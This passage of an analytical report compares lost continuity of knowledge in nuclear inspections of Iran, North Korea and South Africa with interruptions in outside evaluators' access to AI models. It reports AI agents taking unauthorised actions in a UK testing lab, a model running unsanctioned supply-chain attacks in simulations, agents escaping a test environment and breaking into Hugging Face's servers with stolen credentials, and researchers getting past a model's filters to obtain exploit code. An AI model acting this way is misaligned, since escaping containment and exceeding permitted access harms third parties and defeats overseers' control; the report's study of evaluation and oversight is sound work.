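At one site, unlike the others, inspectors had no baseline knowledge to lose. On 12 June 2025, the day of the board's non-compliance finding, Iran told the agency that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the war began that morning.

IAEA inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts were unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency says it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran stated in February 2026 that the site had come under attack, a claim the agency can't check. The agency has offered to examine the design documents at an office in Tehran instead, so far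 without success.

The agency has never observed this plant, so it has no continuity of knowledge to restore and would have to start from the beginning. If Iran had still been applying modified Code 3.1, the agency should have received design information as soon as Iran decided to build the plant, and might have inspected the site before the war.

### What inspectors could still recover

The labels from the previous section apply to Iran as follows. The classification is this report's judgement, based on the agency's findings.

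| What inspectors lost sight of | Last verified | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Production of centrifuge parts, February 2021 to June 2022 | February 2021 | Delayed, if the recordings survive and Iran releases them. The unrecorded months at Karaj are lost. |
| Production of centrifuge parts since June 2022 | February 2021 | Lost |
| Production of heavy water and uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | Lost as a history, though inspectors could measure the stocks Iran shows them |
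| Enriched uranium at the bombed sites | May–June 2025 | Not yet replaced. A new count could set a fresh baseline, but movements since June 2025 may be lost. |
| Nuclear material at undamaged sites other than Bushehr | October 2025 to February 2026 | Replaced after the first war, then interrupted again |
| Bushehr | September 2026 | Replaced at each inspection |

The recordings from 2021 and 2022 may no longer exist. The 2025 strikes destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and hit centrifuge sites in Tehran and Isfahan, so production logs and equipment that could have helped with a reconstruction may also be lost.

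Inspectors have a better chance of accounting for the uranium. If Iran declared where it was and let them in, they could weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and compare the result with the 440.9 kilograms. If they found 400 kilograms at 60 per cent, the missing 41 kilograms would be almost one significant quantity. It could be buried in a collapsed tunnel or held in a hidden store, or it could have leaked from a damaged cylinder. Iran could also have enriched it further, in which case inspectors would have to account for the uranium-235 and not just the total weight. To find out which had happened, they might have to dig through rubble and take samples, and they might never explain some of the difference.

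Inspectors would also need to know whether Iran had produced more uranium in the meantime. Iranian officials plausibly say that enrichment has stopped because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. If so, the calculation is simpler than in the invented case, where the plant might have kept running. But to confirm it, inspectors would have to rule out enrichment at the Isfahan plant they have never seen, or at an undeclared site, using centrifuges that Iran made after the cameras came down. The agency has no reliable count of those centrifuges, so even after carefully measuring the uranium, it would be unsure how much there should be.

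## North Korea and South Africa: rebuilding an unobserved past

Inspectors can sometimes reconstruct events they did not see from the traces those events left. This goes further than a new baseline, which establishes only what exists today. The IAEA attempted it in the early 1990s in North Korea and South Africa, which had both run nuclear programmes for years before accepting full inspection. In North Korea, the agency found discrepancies in the declaration within a few months, but it never learned how much plutonium the declaration had left out. In South Africa, it checked most of a fifteen-year production history.

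### The 1992 discrepancy

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it gave the agency its initial declaration, which included an amount of plutonium usually put at about 90 grams, roughly 1 per cent of the 8 kilograms around which the agency plans its inspections. North Korea said it had separated the plutonium in 1990 from damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. It also said this was the only time it had run the site's reprocessing plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory.

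Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste left over from reprocessing. Plutonium comes in several isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights). The more neutrons a fuel rod absorbs in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, so the ratio of the two indicates how heavily the reactor had irradiated the fuel.

Half of the plutonium-241 in a sample decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then also shows when the plutonium was purified. Plutonium from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990 should all give the same date. The waste retains a little plutonium, which should match the separated plutonium if both came from the same fuel.

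According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium samples matched neither the waste samples nor the history that North Korea had declared for the fuel. The agency's analyses pointed to several reprocessing campaigns, which implied that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much undeclared plutonium there was, because an isotope ratio is the same in a gram as in a kilogram. The agency could say only that it might amount to "grams or kilograms". To narrow the estimate, inspectors needed the rest of the waste, and they suspected that two undeclared sites at Yongbyon were connected with it. In September 1992 North Korea let them briefly visit one site, where they saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had an underground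 level.

In February 1993 the agency formally requested access to both sites. North Korea refused because it considered them military and because the agency had relied on information from a third party. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board then found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and in June North Korea suspended its decision to leave.

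North Korea has disputed the measurements as well as the request. In a memorandum to a treaty conference, it called the inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication" by the agency's staff (DPRK, 1995). Outsiders can't easily check the agency's laboratory work. But if the 1990 campaign was the only one, samples from the two sites would have been North Korea's best chance to show it, and it refused to allow them.

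### What the fuel rods could have shown

The reactor itself offered another way to find out. It had been running since 1986, and North Korea said it still contained its first load of fuel, apart from damaged rods removed during a shutdown of about 100 days in 1989. If operators had secretly replaced much more of the fuel during that shutdown, North Korea could have extracted kilograms of plutonium from the rods they removed.

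Inspectors can estimate a spent fuel rod's burnup, a measure of how much energy its fuel has released, from the radioactive products in the rod. Burnup increases as uranium atoms split, so it reflects how long the rod spent in the reactor. But it also depends on the rod's position, since rods near the centre of a core usually receive more neutrons than rods at the edge.

In a hypothetical reactor, a fuel rod at the centre gains 100 units of burnup a year and a rod at the edge gains 50. After eight years, an original rod has 800 units if it was at the centre and 400 if it was at the edge. A replacement rod that went into the centre after four years also has 400. Inspectors who measure 400 can't tell whether the rod is an original or a replacement unless they know where it was in the reactor.

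If inspectors measured every rod and found none close to 800, they could still conclude that either the operators had replaced the whole core or the reactor had run less than the operators claimed. But if the operators had replaced only some of the rods, they could pass off the replacements as rods from the edge of the core.

The agency therefore wanted to select certain rods as they came out of the reactor, keep them apart from the others and secure them so that it could measure them later. It had explained this to North Korea in February 1993, more than a year before the unloading, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994).

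On 19 April 1994 North Korea announced it would refuel the reactor soon, and on 12 May it said it had begun. The agency asked it to pause until the safeguards measures were in place. North Korea declined, but agreed to receive officials for talks at the end of the month. In a report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), the agency's director general, Hans Blix, wrote that by then North Korea had removed almost half of the fuel, in a pattern that already ruled out some of the measures.

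On 30 May the UN Security Council urged North Korea to unload the reactor in a way that kept the measurements possible. The agency offered three ways of doing so and saw no technical or safety reason to reject any of them. North Korea replied that its own method would also allow later measurements. The agency answered that it could not use this method to determine whether anyone had diverted fuel in earlier years or whether the rods were the reactor's first core. Unloading continued, and in early June Blix reported that the opportunity had gone and the situation was "irreversible".

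North Korea had removed about 8,000 rods, according to The Independent. They stayed in a storage pond at the reactor under the agency's seals and cameras, and in September 1994 the agency was reasonably confident that nobody had diverted any of them. The agency therefore had continuity of knowledge over the rods from the unloading onwards, but had lost the best evidence of what the reactor had done before. Unlabelled AI checkpoints might pose a similar problem, since every file could be intact with no reliable way to put them in order.

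### A gap that inspectors partly closed

The agency had more success at the reprocessing plant, where the gap was shorter. During 1993 North Korea argued that it needed to accept only enough inspection to maintain "continuity of safeguards". The agency replied that seals and cameras are of little use without regular visits. When inspectors returned to the plant in March 1994, they found broken seals and surveillance equipment that had not worked for parts of the previous thirteen months.

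Inspectors took samples and measured gamma radiation at selected points around the plant in March and again in May. Recently irradiated fuel is intensely radioactive, so reprocessing it would probably have left contamination that operators would struggle to remove completely. The gamma measurements and the first sample results showed no sign of such reprocessing. This evidence was weaker than an unbroken recording, but it made the most worrying explanation of the gap less likely. North Korea refused a request to repeat the gamma measurements in July.

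### Eight years of watching a freeze

Under the Agreed Framework, an October 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its main plutonium facilities in return for two modern power reactors and fuel oil. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor five facilities. They could see that the facilities were not operating, but they made little progress on the undeclared plutonium.

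In September 1995 the agency gave North Korea a list of the information it had to preserve so that inspectors could check the 1992 declaration later. North Korea wanted to link preserving this information to progress on the new reactors, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996). North Korea would not let the agency install monitoring equipment on the waste tanks. It also put off discussing the suspected waste sites and the pilot plant that had made the first core. It said it had already dismantled the plant. The agency warned that without early agreement it might never be able to verify the declaration.

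From April 1996, workers sealed the spent rods in cans for long-term storage. Inspectors could confirm that each rod was irradiated fuel, but North Korea did not allow them to measure the total plutonium. To measure it later, inspectors might have to reopen the cans, at considerable cost, and accept a less accurate result.

North Korea had a reason to wait, because the unanswered question about its past was probably one of the few things it could still trade, and it would have gained little by answering it before the reactors were built. But evidence can deteriorate or disappear while governments negotiate over it.

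The freeze collapsed in December 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The following year it said it had reprocessed the 8,000 rods, which would have destroyed what remained of the record in the fuel. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Under a new agreement, inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor facilities that North Korea had shut down or sealed. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, and they have not returned since.

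### What satellites can replace

Since 2009 the agency has followed North Korea's programme from satellite images and published material. The images show quite well whether a reactor is running, because a running reactor must release heat. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes cooling water flowing from the small reactor, with eleven pauses of a few days and one of up to 26 days. At a newer reactor nearby, steam and melting river ice in December 2023 showed that the discharged water was warm, which meant the reactor had started up.

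With an assumed power level, these operating times give a rough estimate of how much plutonium the small reactor has made. They don't show whether North Korea has extracted the plutonium, so the agency also watches a steam plant that serves the reprocessing building. The plant ran for part of the summer of 2023, which the agency considered consistent with waste treatment or maintenance.

Enrichment is harder to follow because a centrifuge hall gives off little that a satellite can see. In June 2025 the agency could say only that a new building at Yongbyon resembled a suspected enrichment site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, according to UN News (2025). In its annual report of 28 August 2026, the agency said that a new building, apparently the same one, was the second enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

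The IAEA's assessment of the new enrichment plant at Yongbyon depended on photographs from North Korea's own state media. Kim Jong Un visited the plant in June 2026, and the agency matched the pictures of the interior with satellite images taken during construction, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The photographs showed centrifuges on two floors, and the agency calculated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades. It also reported signs that an annex at Kangson, built in 2024, had begun operating in January.

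The figure of 28 cascades describes the building's capacity, but not how many centrifuges work, how far they enrich the uranium or how much they have produced. North Korea also chose which plant to photograph, and it may have others. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment facilities, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The agency's recent findings cover three, two at Yongbyon and one at Kangson, though the minister and the agency may define a facility differently.

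In November 2026 the agency's current director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that North Korea had built a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant since mid-September. The agency accepts that remote monitoring does not keep pace with such changes. In its 2018 report, quoted by Good Morning America, it described its knowledge of the programme as limited and wrote that "this knowledge is declining".

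### Nuclear archaeology

If inspectors return, they may still find evidence in the reactor itself, even if the fuel can no longer provide it. In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) described how inspectors could use permanent parts of a nuclear facility to check a state's account of its past production. Fuel passes through a reactor in a few years, but the core's structure usually stays in place for the reactor's whole life, and neutrons gradually alter it.

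Researchers at an American government laboratory, Pacific Northwest, developed this idea into the graphite isotope ratio method. It suits reactors like the small one at Yongbyon, whose core is a stack of graphite blocks, and works as follows:

1. Inspectors cut small samples of graphite from several places in the core.
2. A laboratory measures the isotopes of impurities in the graphite, such as boron and titanium. Even very pure graphite contains traces of them.
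3. Neutrons change these isotope ratios at known rates, so analysts can calculate how many neutrons passed through each sampled place.
4. A computer model of the reactor extends the results to the whole core and converts the total into an amount of plutonium.

The method's developers have reported errors of a few per cent in the lifetime total. These errors matter more for larger programmes. An error of 4 per cent would be 1.6 kilograms for a small reactor that had made 40 kilograms of plutonium, well below a significant quantity, but 2 tonnes, or 250 significant quantities, for a large weapons state that had made 50 tonnes.

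The reactor's graphite could, in principle, have helped answer the question the 1994 unloading left open. The reactor stood idle throughout the freeze, so its graphite recorded only the neutrons from before the unloading. If that record had implied much more plutonium than the 8,000 rods contained, some fuel would have been missing. But the reactor restarted in 2003, and the same blocks have since been exposed to neutrons from many more years of operation. A sample taken now would give the total since 1986, and inspectors would have to subtract a long period of production they didn't observe.

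Fetter's other technique applies to enrichment. An enrichment plant leaves behind large amounts of depleted uranium, and the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 in a container can indicate whether the plant was making reactor fuel or highly enriched uranium when the container was filled. This works only if the state has kept the containers and inspectors can find them. With either technique, inspectors learn how much a facility made but need other evidence to establish where the material went.

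Researchers have since proposed combining such measurements with operating records, simulations and tests of reprocessing waste. A state presenting a false history would then have to make all of them agree.

### South Africa opens its records

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement in September. It had produced highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989, largely outside international inspection, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that South Africa's declaration was complete.

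A team worked on this from December 1991 to August 1992. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team could visit every location it asked to see. South Africa first offered operating records from the pilot enrichment plant that had made the highly enriched uranium. The team said it needed more, and received the accounts of a second enrichment plant, import records, the operator's figures for unaccounted-for material, and data on the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980.

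The team used the records to calculate a balance of uranium-235 for each plant, comparing the amount that went in with the amounts in the enriched product and the leftover depleted uranium. Both balances showed an apparent discrepancy, which the team thought might come from poor accounting. The pilot plant's operator had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking its measurements of the depleted uranium, because that material was worth so little.

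This explanation is plausible because small errors add up in a large quantity of leftovers. An error of 0.03 percentage points in the enrichment of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium amounts to 30 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than a significant quantity. But a diversion could produce the same discrepancy, so the team needed evidence that didn't depend on the depleted uranium.

The team compared the declared production with transfers between plants, records of which equipment had been running, and electricity use. Enrichment takes a great deal of power, and a plant that had secretly made much more than South Africa declared should have used more electricity or run for longer. The team checked records at random and looked closely at periods when production had changed, such as the almost two years from August 1979 when technical problems stopped the pilot plant from making enriched uranium.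 The records agreed with one another and with the declared output. To forge them, South Africa would have had to keep several kinds of record consistent over fifteen years.

The team concluded that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, a weaker claim than that it was complete. Apart from the discrepancies, South Africa had withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities.

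### What South Africa had left out

On 24 March 1993, six months after the report, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) puts the number of devices at seven. *South Africa* (2023), an archived note from the time of the disclosure, gives six, probably because South Africa never finished the seventh.

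South Africa had returned the uranium from its weapons to its declared stock before the inspections began, so the disclosure did not by itself contradict the 1992 conclusion. But it did show how much a sound account of nuclear material can leave out. The team had visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, and correctly found no evidence of nuclear testing, since no test had taken place. However, South Africa had drilled two shafts there in the 1970s for an underground test, and the team's description of the site mentions only a metal building with a concrete floor and a ramp.

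After the disclosure, the agency added nuclear weapons experts to the team and extended its work to the former weapons programme. South Africa said it had already destroyed the weapon components, drawings and computer software. This made the weapons harder to rebuild, but inspectors could no longer compare the original designs with what South Africa told them. They were better able to account for the uranium than for what South Africa's engineers had learned.

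### Four conditions for reconstruction

The two cases suggest four conditions under which inspectors can reconstruct a history they did not observe. These conditions are not an official IAEA test.

| Condition | North Korea | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Durable traces | Present in the plutonium, waste, fuel and graphite | Present in the uranium and the plants |
| Preserved order and labelling | Lost for the fuel rods in 1994 | Mostly kept, since records linked material to plants and dates |
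| Original records | Too few to explain the discrepancies | Production records survived from the mid-1970s, but not the weapon drawings |
| Cooperative owner | Cooperated briefly, then refused key sites and measurements | Gave access to every site requested, but concealed the weapons programme until 1993 |

Of the available evidence, durable traces depend least on the owner's honesty. A few samples were enough to cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, and its officials may not have expected them to reveal so much. But to work out how much was missing, inspectors also needed access to the waste sites, the positions of the rods and the operating records, all of which North Korea controlled. Iran had similar control over the recordings from its centrifuge workshops.

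Cooperation made the biggest difference between the two countries, even though South Africa was not fully open. South Africa gave inspectors enough separate records to test its claim about how much uranium it had made. Inspectors were also lucky that those records still existed, because a safeguards agreement requires a state to keep records for only five years, and South Africa could have thrown most of them away without breaking any rule.

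## How access to AI models has been interrupted

Known interruptions in AI evaluation have usually lasted weeks, whereas nuclear inspectors have lost access for months or years at a time. A lost week matters more in AI evaluation, because there is little time for testing before a release and newer models soon follow. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later.

### What counts as an interruption

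An access interruption is any period in which an evaluator cannot see a model, record or process that it could see before or was due to see. The definition includes what an evaluator was due to see, because an evaluator can miss a new model without losing any access it already had. Where access is voluntary, "due" may mean only that the developer has provided similar access in the past.

A refusal counts as an interruption only if the outsider already had access or had reason to expect it. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked OpenAI for logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. OpenAI replied without releasing them, and in a second letter Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the reply "insufficient". This was not an interruption, because Casar had never had the logs and nothing suggests that OpenAI had promised them. It would have been one if OpenAI had agreed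 to give an evaluator the same logs and then withheld them.

Interruptions differ in what the evaluator loses and in who causes the loss. The table gives possible examples and is not an official classification.

| What the evaluator loses | Caused by the developer | Caused by a government | Caused by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Retires it or ends the agreement | Bans its export | Stops testing for safety reasons |
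| A version | Withholds a new one, or replaces the old one without notice | Asks the developer to withhold it | Lacks the time or staff to test it |
| Internal records | Deletes logs or stops sharing them | Classifies them | Deletes its copies when a contract ends |
| Contact with staff | Dismisses them or tells them not to talk | Bars foreign nationals from the work | Withdraws its own people |

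An evaluator who loses access to a model can run no more tests on it. One who doesn't get access to a new version may still have an older model from the same family, and may be tempted to assume that the new one behaves similarly. An evaluator without internal records can still query the model but knows less about how the company trained or used it. Company staff often know which records exist and what has changed recently, so an evaluator who loses touch with them may not know what to ask for.

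Who can end an interruption depends largely on who caused it. A developer that has retired a model can usually restore access if it kept the weights, but it can't overrule a government order to suspend access.

Evaluators seem to cause interruptions least often, though the IAEA caused one in June 2025 when it stopped inspections in Iran for safety reasons. AI evaluators may face similar decisions. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) taking unauthorised actions in its lab, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By 1 October the institute had changed the security of its evaluations, but it is unclear whether the institute suspended any tests in the meantime.

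### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

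The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company later said that weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, says the official justification referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States".

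Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, a little under three weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic's other partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because the company was still coordinating their access with the government. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks.

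Evaluators who used Fable 5 as ordinary customers lost access, because every customer did. The interruption may have had little effect on their work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a study of how well models analyse business cases, reports Fable 5's results separately from its main experiments. It mentions the interruption, but gives the model's release near the end of the study as the reason for reporting them separately. Fable 5 scored 88.0 per cent, almost the same as the 88.4 per cent for an older Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6.

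It is not publicly known whether evaluators with special arrangements lost access too. The US government, the UK institute and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic has not said which of them still had access on 12 June or whether any kept it afterwards. The order's published wording makes no exception for evaluators, so it would have covered British staff at the UK institute if they were still using the models.

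At least one evaluator apparently did some testing during the shutdown. After 12 June, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique the Amazon researchers had found. By 30 June, Anthropic had reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI must therefore have had some access before the public did. Anthropic also wrote that expert safety researchers, whom it did not name, "continue to red-team" Fable 5, meaning that they were still trying to get round its safeguards.

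Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. An evaluator who ran the same coding test in early June and again in July might have recorded a lower score in July because of the filter, even if the model was just as capable. Anthropic announced the change, so a careful evaluator could allow for it.

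OpenAI came under pressure as well as Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW reported that the company had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. RUSI's analysis objects less to such limits than to the way officials set them, using criteria that outsiders cannot see. It contrasts this with the European Union, where the power to demand access to a model comes from a published law.

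### The UK institute and the September models

The UK institute had tested several Anthropic models before September 2026. In April it published results for an early version of Mythos, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access. The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, reported that comparable American organisations did get access and that no major model had bypassed the institute in this way before. Anthropic said in its announcement that only "a set of US organisations" had the model (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company added that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

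The announcement gave no reason for leaving out the institute, and Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision when TNW covered it. British officials reportedly feared that the decision signaled a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies.

The institute (AISI) still had access to at least one other developer's new model. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of the model's release on 3 September, before the public could use it. On 28 September, AISI published a new evaluation. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

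By then the institute's access to OpenAI's models was also in doubt. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day.

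The official reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. A senior official also told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The security reason is plausible, because a model that is good at finding software flaws might find them in American government systems, and officials may want to fix those flaws before anyone else can look for them. The claim about existing policy is harder to judge. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier, which fits the policy only if American testers had seen the model first.

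The request nominally meant a delay for the institute, not a ban, but a delay can make an evaluator miss the whole pre-release period if the developer doesn't wait. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request reportedly concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before the request became public.

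Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The reports don't give the date of the White House's request, so it is unclear from them whether the request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1.

The British response was restrained. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and that no country could deal with the risks alone.

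Miles Brundage, whose work on AI auditing calls for outside checks on developers, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American tests could not fully replace the British ones. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more exclusions because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology.

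McBride's prediction soon looked too pessimistic, at least in the short term. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that companies could again give the institute early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. Because both the request and its reversal became public through newspapers, their exact terms are difficult to know.

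The institute did get early access to a later model. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. It is unclear whether the institute ever tested Mythos 5.1 or the three models launched on 22 September. It could probably have bought ordinary customer access to those three, though without the special versions and settings that evaluators need. It could not have done this for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not sell to the public. If the institute never received that model, its record of the Mythos family is missing a version.

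### Retired models and unannounced changes

Developers also interrupt access when they retire old models, which happens regularly but attracts much less attention. They do this partly because keeping a model available takes computing power that they could use for newer ones. Evaluators who reached the model through the company's servers can then no longer repeat old tests or run new ones, even if the company keeps the weights. Unlike Fable 5's users in June, however, they usually get notice and have a chance to run their last tests.

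A developer can also change a model's weights or configuration without changing its name. The evaluator can still query the model, so access appears uninterrupted, but the version it began testing is no longer available.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks of equal difficulty. The model solves 50 of the first 100. The developer then installs an update without telling anyone, and the model solves 70 of the second 100. The evaluator reports a success rate of 60 per cent, which is wrong for both versions. Repeating some of the first 100 tasks might reveal the update, but a smaller change would be easy to miss because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

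It is hard to know how often a model changes during outside tests, since evaluators can report only the changes they notice. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may still be changing quickly just before its release, so the risk is probably greatest then.

Evaluators of Fable 5 faced a related problem. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in Fable 5's place. Anthropic had disclosed this, but it was still easy to overlook. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that answers in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, did not mention the switch. The tool recorded it in a separate log, so evaluators who didn't search that log could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

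Most evaluators instead used the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, and it behaved differently. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) examined 1,945 refused requests and found that the API named Fable 5 as the responding model every time. The study took this as evidence that the switch to Opus 4.8 described in Anthropic's documentation was not happening. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, this was because evaluators had to turn the switch on themselves when using the API, and otherwise the model just refused.

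The refusals made some results nearly useless for measuring the underlying model's ability. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions, and the study could score only six answers. Patients and doctors can still learn from this result what to expect from the product. An evaluator who could switch off the filters could have measured how well the underlying model diagnoses rare diseases. Other evaluators had to count refusals as failures, let Opus 4.8 answer, or leave the refused questions out.

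### Staff who talk to evaluators

Evaluators also learn from a developer's employees, and they can lose this source even if their access to models doesn't change. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised that possibility, but it is not clear that any evaluator lost information.

The dispute goes back to a security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

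Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not give details of what they had shared.

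The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

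The two accounts conflict over motive, but both could be partly right about the facts. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about what he could tell it. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules were.

METR had already published its report on the incident, and neither account suggests that OpenAI withdrew METR's formal access. Evaluators are more likely to lose information that employees who work with a model every day might volunteer, such as a recent change to a filter or the existence of a useful log. The researchers said that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made staff less willing to speak openly about safety. If so, employees may tell evaluators less even when the rules allow them to talk, and evaluators will struggle to notice because they don't know what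 they would otherwise have heard.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling confidential information, and a company that fears leaks may also reduce evaluators' formal access. But evaluators who depend on conversations with a few employees are in a weak position whichever side is right. In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, where they might see more firsthand.

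## What an evaluator no longer knows after a gap

Evaluators who regain access can test a model again, but a new test doesn't tell them everything they missed. An argument modelled on nuclear safeguards explains why:

1. A test result concerns one model, in one configuration, at one time.
2. The model and its configuration can change while the evaluator is away.
3. Some of what happens during the gap leaves no trace.
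4. So the evaluator can't simply carry earlier assurance forward, and a later test restores only part of it.

There is a reasonable objection to each of the first three steps. None of them defeats the argument, but each narrows it.

### Snapshots and comparisons

A test covers only the model and settings the evaluator had at the time. If outside evaluators only ever had such snapshots, an interruption in access can't take away their continuity of knowledge, because they never had it.

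Even with five weeks of access before a model's release, an outside evaluator does not observe most of its development. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, no outside evaluator had continuous access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for more than three weeks before its release. The longest period for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4, longer than Charnock and colleagues thought any company had allowed, but did not name the evaluators.

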